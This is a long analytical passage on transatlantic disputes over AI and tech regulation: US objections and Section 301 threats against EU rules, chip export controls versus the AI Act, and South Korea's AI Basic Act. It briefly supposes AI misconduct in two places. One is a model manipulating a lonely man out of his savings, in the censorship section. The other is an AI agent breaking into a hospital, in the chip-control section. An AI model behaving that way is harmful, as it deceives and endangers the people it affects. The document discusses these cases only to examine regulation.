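The Trump administration has objected to European technology rules since early 2025, long before the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of its complaints are about two EU laws other than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and business customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how platforms handle illegal content and other risks. American officials tend to make several objections at once, and some apply to the AI Act much better than others.

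### Foreign rule over American companies

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he also invited other countries to follow the American approach to regulation "if it makes sense for your nations", so he seems to accept that they may decide against it.

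Ten days later, President Trump made the objection official in the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), a memorandum to his economic and trade officials. He wrote that foreign governments had "increasingly exerted extraterritorial authority over American companies". He did not mention the AI Act. His examples included taxes on digital services, limits on moving data across borders and laws that make streaming services fund local productions, all of which he said violated American sovereignty.

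Most of those measures are not extraterritorial in Scott's sense. A French tax on advertising shown to people in France, for example, has an obvious link to French territory. The objection is stronger against the AI Act, because some of its duties affect how a developer trains a model or guards a building in Texas.

Trump also complained that foreign rules were "exposing our sensitive information to potentially hostile foreign regulators". This worry has become more relevant to AI because the Commission can now ask for a model's weights, which may be a developer's most valuable secret. The AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential and secure, but nobody could undo a theft of the weights from the Commission's evaluators.

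Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, also appeals to sovereignty. In December 2025 he said that the EU was "going to protect our tech sovereignty", according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax* reports that he also stressed that the EU's rules were "democratically adopted". That is a good defence of rules for sales in Europe, but a weaker one when a European rule changes the product that Americans use, because European voters cannot speak for Americans. An argument from self-determination would have to start with such cases.

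### Discrimination

In the same memorandum, Trump accused foreign governments of regulating American digital companies more heavily than their own. Nagrath (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applies this argument to AI in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots also receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic. Nagrath concludes that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs.

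A European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that EU rules apply equally and fairly to all companies. That is true of the AI Act's text, since a French developer that crossed the threshold would have the same duties as a Californian one. In late 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for models with self-regulation, partly because they feared the rules would also hurt European developers such as Mistral AI.

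A neutral threshold can still have a discriminatory purpose, because legislators may know in advance who will cross it. This suspicion is more plausible for the DMA, since five of the seven "gatekeepers" it regulates are American, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*. The others are the EU-based Booking.com and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. But size is a sensible criterion for a law about market power, and training compute is a rough but sensible one for a law about dangerous abilities. Nagrath's figures show that American developers lead the market, but a critic would need more than that to show discrimination, such as a European company that met the criteria but escaped the duties.

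Nagrath also objects that fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover, including revenue that has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year. Nagrath cites a maximum fine of 7%, but that applies to prohibited uses of AI, and the limit for providers of models is 3%. For Microsoft, 3% would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two thirds of its yearly AI revenue. For a company with the same AI revenue and no other products, the maximum would be about $390 million. The complaint about proportion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of discrimination, because a diversified German company would have the same problem.

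### Lost revenue

Trump's memorandum also accused foreign governments of "appropriating revenues" that should benefit Americans. In July 2026, he wrote that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that the EU's fines on Google alone equalled more than 2% of the EU budget and exceeded many member states' contributions to it (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026, which gives his statement in Chinese).

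The EU has a financial interest in its fines, which go into its budget and reduce what member states must contribute. The Commission says it acts for consumers and fair competition. The fine that angered Trump in July was €890 million, or about $1 billion. That is less than a day's revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of $403 billion the year before. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or about $40 billion in this case, so the EU does not seem to have been trying to take as much as it could.

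This objection has barely applied to the AI Act so far. The Act imposes no tax, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers for only a few months.

### Censorship

Vance was criticizing the DSA when he promised in Paris that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He said that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considered misinformation. In his memorandum, Trump then told officials to investigate whether any EU country or the United Kingdom was leading American companies to undermine free speech.

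The Commission usually replies that the DSA does not define which speech is illegal, and that it gives users a right to challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts. Vance's concern applies less to the AI Act, because it doesn't require developers to make their models avoid lawful opinions.

The code of practice's duty to assess harmful manipulation comes closest to such a requirement. A model that talks a lonely man into giving away his savings is clearly manipulative, but it is harder to say when arguing for an unpopular policy becomes manipulation. A cautious developer might make its model avoid all political arguments and then sell the same version in the United States. But signatories set their own risk thresholds, so a developer could justify a threshold that does not restrict ordinary political argument.

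### Losing ground to China

ITIF (2026) recounts that Trump has said foreign digital taxes and digital market rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". He was wrong about the DMA, which covers ByteDance. The AI Office has also sent binding requests to several Chinese AI companies.

Nagrath argues more carefully that the AI Act costs Chinese developers little because they have few European customers, with just 0.03% of chatbot traffic. They can spend the money they save on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Large fines would leave American companies with less to invest and could make them wary of trying anything new.

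However, Chinese developers avoid the costs of complying by going without European customers. In case A of the earlier example, Europe was worth 12 units of profit to the developer and complying cost 5, so the rule reduced its advantage over a rival with no European business from 12 units to 7.

The argument would be stronger if European rules delayed new models worldwide, since a few months can matter in a close race. It would also be stronger if Chinese companies could ignore the rules and keep their European users, as DeepSeek did for a time in Italy. But such evasion is a reason for the EU to enforce its rules against Chinese developers too.

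### From tariff threats to visa bans

In his memorandum, Trump promised tariffs and other measures against foreign governments whose fines, taxes or regulations were discriminatory or disproportionate. The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Trump's first administration had used against European taxes on digital services. That dispute ended in a deal before any tariffs took effect, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025).

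Under Section 301, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) can investigate a foreign practice after a petition or on its own initiative. A committee of officials from several departments reviews the complaint, holds public hearings and recommends a response. ITIF explains that the practice doesn't have to break a trade agreement, as long as it is unreasonable and burdens American commerce. The United States could therefore act against the AI Act without showing that the Act discriminates.

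Under Section 301, the United States uses access to its market much as the EU does under the AI Act, but those who lose access under Section 301 often cannot meet the condition for regaining it. An American developer can comply with the AI Act by changing its own conduct, while a Portuguese winemaker facing a retaliatory tariff depends on the EU to change its law.

In an August 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU accepted a 15% tariff on many of its exports and promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". American officials soon accused it of breaking that promise. On 5 September, after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion in a competition case, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation in a post (Fortnam (2025), *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

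On 16 December the USTR named European companies that might suffer if the EU continued, including Siemens, SAP, Spotify, DHL and Mistral AI. It said that American law allowed it to impose fees or restrictions on foreign services. Mistral therefore faced a threat of exclusion much like the one American developers face under the AI Act. But Mistral had not written the European rules, and it had signed the code of practice, which bound it to much the same promises as OpenAI.

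The USTR extended its warning to other countries that pursued "an EU-style strategy", so it may also have hoped to discourage the *de jure* Brussels effect. The Korea Times (2026) reported that by April 2026 Greer was seeking "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU.

A week after the United States published the list, the State Department barred Thierry Breton and four European campaigners against hate speech and disinformation from entering the country. Breton had been the European commissioner responsible for the DSA and had also overseen the AI Act. The department accused all five of helping to censor Americans. Unlike a tariff, which affects a whole economy, a visa ban punishes a person for helping to make or promote a law, so it may deter officials who would never pay a tariff themselves.

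### The July 2026 announcement

The dispute over fines escalated in late July 2026. On 21 July, a group of American lawmakers publicly urged Trump to investigate the DMA and the DSA under Section 301 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Greer said the fine created "massive uncertainty" for American exporters (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*).

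On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation into the EU's treatment of American technology companies and said he expected high tariffs to follow. ITIF (2026) welcomed the announcement the same day and again criticised the DMA.

Trump described his social media post as notice of an immediate investigation. Under the Trade Act, the Trade Representative opens a case by publishing a notice in the Federal Register and requesting talks with the foreign government. It is unclear whether Greer ever published such a notice. Press accounts of Trump's post mention fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon but not the AI Act. None of those fines could have come from the AI Act's rules for models, because the Commission would not have the power to impose fines under them for another nine days.

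The United States was also pursuing other Section 301 cases, which are easy to confuse with this one:

| Subject | Beginning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods made with forced labour | 12 March 2026 | Tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies from 24 July |
| Excess manufacturing capacity | 11 March 2026 | Findings against 14 economies, including the EU, and proposed tariffs in November |
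| European fines on American technology companies | Trump's announcement of 24 July 2026 | No clear sign of a formal notice |

The November findings concern industries such as steel, aluminium, chemicals and glass. USTR (2026) announced that Greer had found the economies' practices unreasonable. The tariff on the affected European industries would rise from 15% to 20%, which would break the 2025 trade deal (Elvis Nilsson, *USA hotar EU-handeln igen*, 2026). Those tariffs would add to the general pressure on the EU but would not be a penalty for its technology laws.

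### Whether the pressure worked

The most plausible example of a European concession on AI is the delay of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the amendments of July 2026, most apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts apply from 2 August 2028.

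The timing is consistent with American pressure having influenced the Commission. It ruled out any pause in early July 2025 but was proposing one by November, after the trade deal and Trump's first threat over Google. American companies will benefit from a pause, since they supply many high-risk systems in Europe.

But there were other good reasons for the delay. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and many member states had not appointed the authorities that would supervise them. More than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's economy shaped the Commission's agenda, also called for one.

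American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but it looks like a minor cause. The duties for general-purpose models fall most heavily on American developers, so if the EU had been trying to please Washington, it would probably have loosened those first. It left them unchanged, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule, nine days after Trump's announcement.

The dispute over Europe's supply-chain laws followed a similar pattern. These laws make large companies answer for the environmental and social effects of their suppliers abroad. The EU had already narrowed them because European businesses complained, as Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports. But on 14 August the United States still demanded further cuts, citing the EU's promises in the trade deal (CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments*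 (2026)).

American pressure worked better on Canada, which depends far more on the American market than the EU does. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, hours before it was due to begin.

American pressure may also have backfired in the EU. The journalist Mark Scott argues in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) that the turning point for European officials was Trump's failed attempt to take over Greenland in early 2026, which hardened their resolve to depend less on American technology. In June the Commission proposed measures to build more chips and AI infrastructure in Europe. Scott doubts that Europe has the money or the unity to carry this through, and the Commission had wanted more independence even before the dispute. Still, an American threat to withdraw technology or trade now gives Europeans another reason to look for alternatives.

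American pressure could weaken the AI Act without changing its text, and some of the effects would be hard to see from outside. The Commission might drop an investigation, choose a smaller fine or wait until a trade negotiation is over. Even a rumour of this would weaken the EU's leverage. In case A, complying costs the developer 5 and exclusion costs it 12. The developer complies if it expects an even chance of exclusion, because breaking the rule would then cost 6 on average. If it comes to believe that fear of tariffs has reduced the chance to one in three, the average cost falls to 4 and it breaks the rule.

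### American law over foreign chips

The United States has long claimed authority over what foreign companies do abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that relied on American technology. European governments called this a breach of international law, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

The main tool today is the foreign direct product rule, part of American export law. A product made entirely outside the United States can need an American licence if its manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or equipment based on them. The Commerce Department used the rule in 2020 to cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan. In October 2022 it extended the approach to advanced AI chips for China generally.

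Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The factory needs an American licence to fill the order because it uses American machines and design software, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. American officials will probably refuse the licence. Because the rule depends on where the tools come from, it is closer to what Scott calls extraterritorial than the AI Act is. An American developer can avoid the Act by not selling in Europe, but the Taiwanese factory would have to replace much of its equipment to avoid the American rule.

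The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have gone much further. The Biden administration published it in its last week in office, and companies were to comply from 15 May. It divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies could get advanced AI chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries would face a limit on how much computing power they could import, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that met American security standards.
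- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo would get almost none.

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the close allies. Portugal was in the middle group, along with Kenya, so the American government, which voters in neither country had elected, would have limited how many AI chips each could buy. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It could cover a model that a foreign company had trained in its own country, if the company had used chips subject to American export controls.

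European commissioners objected at once that the EU should be able to buy chips without limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Trump's officials thus accepted a version of foreigners' complaint about American rules. On the same day, however, the department warned companies around the world that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

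Since then, the United States has relied on older controls, individual licences and deals with governments such as those of the Gulf states. It has also loosened some limits on China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy the next month. This makes the complaint about lost revenue less credible, since the United States was demanding a share of another country's spending on chips made in Taiwan.

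### The Dutch version of the same objection

The next step may be the MATCH Act, a bill that members of Congress have discussed since April 2026. It would force allies to tighten their controls on chip exports to China (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). According to Elvis Nilsson, the bill would require the administration to threaten allies with an export ban if they sold chips or related products that could end up in China.

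The bill's most important target is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. The Biden administration had already persuaded the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said the new bill might prevent the company from doing business in China at all. He told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

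On 30 November Sjoerdsma asked the EU's other trade ministers for help. They supported him in principle but thought it too early to discuss how to respond. Šefčovič said that such measures between partners should be "agreed not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). Greer told the meeting that the matter was with Congress. Sjoerdsma's speech closely resembled Trump's memorandum. Each government objects when another government's law reaches its companies, while accepting that its own law should reach foreign companies.

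American officials could defend the difference on national security grounds. Their controls are meant to keep powerful chips from a military rival, while the DMA covers app stores and search results. That distinction holds fairly well for the DMA but not for the AI Act's safety duties, which also concern weapons and large cyberattacks.

Americans could also argue that a country may decide who gets technology it invented. But Europeans can equally argue that they may decide what companies sell them, and the United States claims authority over a tool even after it has passed through several owners, in transactions that involve no Americans.

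The United States therefore cannot consistently object to the AI Act merely because it is foreign law that affects American companies. This doesn't settle whether the Act is legitimate. An American who opposes both chip controls and the AI Act is consistent, and narrower complaints about excessive fines or the safety of model weights do not depend on how the Commerce Department restricts ASML's sales.

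### Control through supply and control through sales

Chip controls and the AI Act both give a government influence over developers abroad. The Act threatens their income from Europe, while chip controls threaten their ability to build a model.

| | Chip controls | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers most exposed | Those that need more advanced chips than they can get elsewhere | Those with many paying customers in Europe |
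| When the threat is strongest | Before training | When the model is about to go on sale, and while it is on sale |
| Effect on a developer with no European sales | The same as on any other | Very little |
| What the government mainly controls | How much computing power the developer has | How the developer documents, tests and protects its model |
| Ways to escape | Smuggling, renting computing power abroad, using Chinese chips, training more efficiently | Leaving the market or making a separate European version |

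A supplier can threaten a developer with a larger loss than a customer can. The developer in the earlier example earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe and made a profit of 12 there, so at the same margin its worldwide profit would be 60. The threat of exclusion from Europe could make it accept conditions that cost up to 12. If it couldn't compete at all without new chips, a government that controlled their supply could make it accept conditions that cost up to 60.

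Control over the supply of chips also reaches cases that the AI Act misses. A developer that keeps a dangerous model in-house has no European sales to lose, but it still needed chips to train the model. The withdrawn diffusion rule offered some companies more chips if they protected their data centres. A government could impose safety rules in the same way, for example by requiring companies to contain AI agents during tests.

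In practice, American controls have mostly limited how many chips foreign developers get and have rarely set conditions on how they use them. The controls have also left gaps. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and could legally sell to China until late 2023. Chips also keep working if the government later changes its mind, so the threat to withhold them weakens once a developer has them, whereas the EU can renew its threat to stop a developer's sales every year.

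Chip controls also give foreign companies a reason to avoid relying on American technology, as Huawei has tried to do. Market-access rules give developers less reason to look for alternatives, because a developer that resents European law can't replace a market of 450 million people.

The EU also has some power over the supply of chips, since advanced chip factories need ASML's machines. European governments have used this power to limit chipmaking in China, largely at America's request, but not to make developers test or contain their models. To use it on American developers, they would have to put conditions on the factories that make those developers' chips. Doing so would cause harm far beyond AI, and the United States would almost certainly retaliate. The MATCH Act would give Washington more say over how Europeans use this power.

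American chip controls help the patients in Lisbon only if the danger comes from a developer that the United States wants to hold back. American developers can buy the chips without promising anything about the safety of people abroad. If one of their agents broke into the hospital, the patients would still depend on American law, the developer's caution or whatever influence the EU gets from its market.

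## South Korea's law and countries with little market power

Few governments can threaten a developer with the loss of a market as large as the EU's. South Korea has about 52 million people, so its experience helps show whether a mid-sized market can gain similar influence. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

### What the Korean law asks of foreign developers

The AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. In *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, the lawyer 이 (2026) gives the example of a company with no server or office in Korea that offers its service in Korean or earns money from Korean users. The wording might also cover a developer with no Korean customers, if someone used its model to attack a hospital in Busan and the attack disrupted the Korean market. As written, the Act therefore relies on something like the effects principle, while the EU's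 duties for models depend on a sale.

Article 36 requires some foreign AI companies without an address or office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, a company may need a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

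- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for ignoring a suspension or corrective order from the ministry.

The representative submits the results of the developer's safety work. It also handles questions about whether a system is "high-impact" and helps keep the documents for such systems accurate and up to date. High-impact systems are those that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in areas such as health care, hiring and loans. If the representative breaks the law while doing these jobs, the law treats the breach as the developer's own.

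The safety duties apply to very few models. *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet. It must have been trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, use the most advanced technology, and be likely to have a broad and serious effect on people's basic rights. The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the ministry. The model from Texas in the earlier example took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would come under the EU's safety duties but not South Korea's.

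| | EU AI Act, duties for models | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the territory | The provider places a model on the EU market | Conduct anywhere affects the Korean market or users |
| Training compute for safety duties | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations, plus two other conditions |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, or about $20,000 |
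| Start of fines | August 2026 | Generally January 2027 at the earliest |

The decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a representative at 20 million won, or about $13,000, however often the company breaks the rule. That is 0.2% of annual AI revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that a company that ignores its duties for high-impact systems can be fined only after it disobeys a corrective order.

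The law's duties already apply, but the ministry is also running a grace period of at least a year. During that time it will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

### Who has complied

By August 2026, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and reported the appointment, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, by the journalist 이 (2026). Google had applied but was still correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished. Anthropic named its Korean subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, as its representative and a legal executive at its American headquarters as the person responsible.

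The delay has several possible causes. Google and OpenAI already had regular contact with the ministry and may not have thought a formal appointment was urgent. They also have Korean subsidiaries, while Article 36 refers to companies without an address or office in Korea. A ministry official says the important question is who runs the service, so a company may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs it. Some companies may also be waiting for the National Assembly to decide on an amendment that would favour Korean subsidiaries as representatives.

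Another official told Son, a reporter for DigitalToday, that companies worried less about the penalty than about how compliance might affect their contracts or their position under international law. This is consistent with the size of the fine, which is too small to give a large developer much reason to hurry.

OpenAI did meet a similar duty under South Korea's privacy law. The privacy commission had told 16 companies, including OpenAI and Google, to name their Korean subsidiaries as representatives by 2 April 2026, and OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April. The duties differ in that the privacy law requires a company only to publish its choice, not to file a report. But DeepSeek also obeyed the privacy commission while defying several European regulators. A regulator's reputation can evidently make up in part for a country's small market.

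OpenAI has also cooperated in ways the law doesn't require. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute to work together on the safety of advanced AI (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). The agreement may give Korean officials more useful information than the name of a representative, but it does not give the ministry the Commission's power to demand a model's weights.

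Suppose the hypothetical developer from earlier sections earns 2 units of revenue in South Korea, a tenth of its EU revenue, which leaves 1.2 in profit at the same margin. It would appoint a representative if that cost 0.1, but it would leave the market rather than pay the 5 units that the rule in case A cost in Europe.

South Korea could still get more than the figure of 1.2 implies by asking for work that the EU has already made the developer do. A new risk assessment might cost 3 units, while translating an existing one might cost 0.1. But South Korea would then mostly get the information that the EU chose to require. A test for a danger that Europeans don't face would have to be cheap enough for the Korean market alone to justify it.

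### The American response

American industry groups objected while the ministry was still drafting the decree. CCIA (2025), a Washington trade association for companies such as Google and Amazon, complained that the draft didn't clearly separate a developer's duties from those of a company that builds AI into its own service. BSA, which represents software companies such as Microsoft, asked the ministry not to rely on a simple compute threshold. It also wanted companies to have to hand over their safety documents only if the authorities were investigating actual harm. The final decree combines the compute threshold with other conditions, but developers must still submit their results.

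*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, asked South Korea to stop using revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies need closer oversight. Korean companies have also complained about the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law*.

The US government's own guide for exporters describes the law as flexible and "distinct from the more prescriptive EU model", and tells them that South Korea remains attractive. But according to ITIF's *The Administration Is Using Section 301 to Fight Unfair Trade Practices*, South Korea also made a broader promise in its trade deal with the United States, which was not to discriminate against American companies in its policy on digital services.

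The safety duties seem compatible with that promise, since they apply equally to a Korean company that trains a large enough model. Article 36 is easier to attack because it covers only foreign companies, but there is a good reason for that. Officials can already reach a company based in Seoul, and a representative gives them a similar way to reach one in San Francisco. American negotiators might not accept this reasoning, especially if most of the companies that meet the thresholds are American.

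South Korea has so far continued to introduce duties of this kind despite the promise. From 21 January 2027, a separate consumer law will require large foreign platforms, including Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, to appoint representatives. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, quotes a Fair Trade Commission official pledging "immediate" investigations of companies that don't comply. Because the rule also covers Alibaba, a Chinese company, it is harder to argue that it is aimed at American companies.

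American pressure also doesn't explain why the AI law is so mild. South Korea enacted it, including the low maximum fine, on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office. The ministry announced the grace period that September, as The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported. Trade talks were under way then, but the grace period also helps Korean companies, which needed time to prepare.

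The trade deal matters more after the grace period ends. Fining OpenAI for having no representative would bring in about $13,000, while even a small risk of higher American tariffs on Korean cars has a far larger expected cost to South Korea. The ministry also wants OpenAI's help with cybersecurity. Its officials may therefore decide not to fine the company, and a developer that expects this has even less reason to comply. The EU faces the same problem when the United States threatens retaliation, but it has a larger market to bargain with and more at stake in each case.

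South Korea also depends on the United States for AI models. In August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, a senior official who had just taken charge of the country's AI strategy, warned that American export controls on the best models could return at any time. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that he cited a control imposed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. A government that fears losing access to a model cannot easily threaten to shut its developer out of the market. Ha wants South Korea to keep building its own models, which would make it less dependent on American ones but would not directly give it more influence over them.

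### Protection that a small country could not win alone

Kenya has even less bargaining power. If the hypothetical developer earned 0.1 units of revenue there, 0.06 of it profit, it would rather leave than spend 0.1 on a representative. Even if Kenya copied the EU's law word for word, the developer might ignore it or stop serving Kenyans.

European rules may protect a country with little market power in ways its own government could not. If the EU makes a developer secure its weights against theft, a criminal will find it harder to steal the model and use it against a bank in Nairobi. Kenya pays nothing for this, doesn't need to employ anyone who can test a frontier model, and avoids a dispute with Washington. The European rule may be better for Kenyans than a Kenyan one, because the developer can't escape it by leaving Kenya.

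European officials tend to describe the spread of their rules as a success for European values. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, said in 2022 that European standards "tend to become global standards". ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* points out that earlier in the same speech he attributed the EU's influence to its prosperity and economic power.

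The case for protection depends on the details of the rule, not on shared values. Kenyans gain little from a safeguard the developer uses only in Europe, and the Act gives Kenya no power to request tests for local dangers such as the mobile-money fraud described earlier.

### Rules made without them

In a January 2026 report on the Global South, ITIF calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the EU uses access to its market to make poorer countries adopt rules they had no part in writing, and that those countries then spend scarce money on enforcement while their small companies struggle with costs that large Western companies can afford. ITIF's funders have included American technology companies such as Google and Amazon. ITIF argues on behalf of countries in the Global South, but its recommendations would also help those companies.

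ITIF's main example of copying is Kenya's 2019 data protection law. According to the report, Kenya borrowed heavily from the GDPR even though the African Union already had its own agreement on the subject, the Malabo Convention. The EU supported the Kenyan bill and later presented it as a model for others.

Kenya had a commercial reason to adopt its data protection law, which is much like the GDPR. Under the GDPR, personal data can flow freely from the EU to another country only if the European Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. One study that ITIF cites found that countries with such a decision had up to 14% more digital trade. But Kenya had not received one when ITIF wrote, so it had adopted the law without getting the main commercial benefit. Of the 16 decisions then in force, ITIF counted only two for countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay.

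The new law also needed an authority to enforce it. Kenya's authority reported a 76% shortage of resources under its plan for 2022 to 2025. In Cape Verde, the data protection authority approved more than 1,300 transfers of data abroad in 2022 but issued no fines. These two cases give some support to ITIF's conclusion that such laws mainly create paperwork.

ITIF's figures on economic harm are weaker. It cites a study that found that restrictions on data had reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. Nearly all of that period came before the GDPR applied, so the figure is weak evidence of the effects of copying it. ITIF also blames the GDPR for laws that require companies to store data inside a country. The GDPR limits transfers abroad but has no general rule that data must stay in the EU.

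This evidence concerns data, and only part of it carries over to AI. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not let the EU declare another country's law adequate. A Kenyan company that wants to sell an AI model in France must comply with the Act even if Kenya has passed a similar law. The EU therefore has much less leverage to press Kenya to copy the AI Act than it had with the GDPR. It could still use aid or trade talks, but that pressure would be less direct.

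The argument about resources, however, is probably stronger for AI. Checking a frontier developer's safety tests takes rarer skills than checking a company's privacy policy, and even the EU's AI Office is short of people who have them. If Kenya copied the AI Act's duties for models, its officials would receive technical reports they had little means to verify.

Governments can also freely choose to copy European laws. ITIF itself quotes an Indonesian deputy minister who called the EU's two main laws on digital platforms "among the best frameworks". India's government studied several countries' laws when drafting its digital competition bill. It would be condescending to assume that such governments can't judge a European law on its merits. Still, a government may find a law attractive partly because Europe is a large customer, and an official's praise doesn't show how much choice the government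 had.

### The postcolonial objection

In *A Brussels Affect*, Terzis and van Hoboken (2024) criticise the same influence for almost opposite reasons. They compare the EU's wish to set a universal standard with older claims to universality, such as the division of the world into "civilised" and "barbaric" peoples. They suggest that international lawyers would recognise the pattern, in which one group presents its own rules as the standard others must meet to count as equals.

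ITIF thinks European rules have been too hard on technology companies, but Terzis and van Hoboken complain that the rules left the companies' business models largely intact, including the large-scale collection of personal data. They also say the rules did little for people in poorer countries who moderate content for online platforms, and that a single centre of rule-making attracts lobbyists. The drafting of the code of practice fits that description well, since American developers had workshops with the chairs while Kenyans had no representatives of their own.

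Terzis and van Hoboken, of the University of Amsterdam, write as European lawyers criticising their own profession. Their essay covers digital law in general and does not measure the AI Act's effects abroad. Their call for research on how European digital policy has affected people elsewhere is sensible, because neither they nor ITIF can speak for Kenyans with much authority.

Both sets of critics agree that outsiders should have had more say in the rules, but their criticisms would lead to very different laws. ITIF wants poorer countries to adopt lighter rules and welcome large technology companies, while Terzis and van Hoboken want people to reconsider what those companies are allowed to do. Kenya's government, for example, could accept the complaint about European influence and still have to choose between these two approaches.

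### Departing from the European model

South Korea's law shows that a country can borrow parts of the European approach without accepting all of it. Its list of high-impact uses, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, overlaps heavily with the EU's list of high-risk uses. Both lists include hiring, loans, student assessment and medical devices. Both laws also use a compute threshold and require some foreign companies to have a local representative.

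But the Korean law puts more emphasis on developing AI. In the list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 articles concern the development of AI technology and the AI industry, and ten concern ethics and trust. The development articles provide, for example, for help with the cost of using AI services and for policies on data centres. The law has no equivalent of the AI Act's list of banned uses, and its fines are far smaller.

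In 2026 a South Korean government agency commissioned a study of how the EU, the United States, China and others regulate foreign companies through representatives, with a view to revising South Korea's own rules. This looks more like the experimentation Crum predicted than the adoption of a finished European standard.

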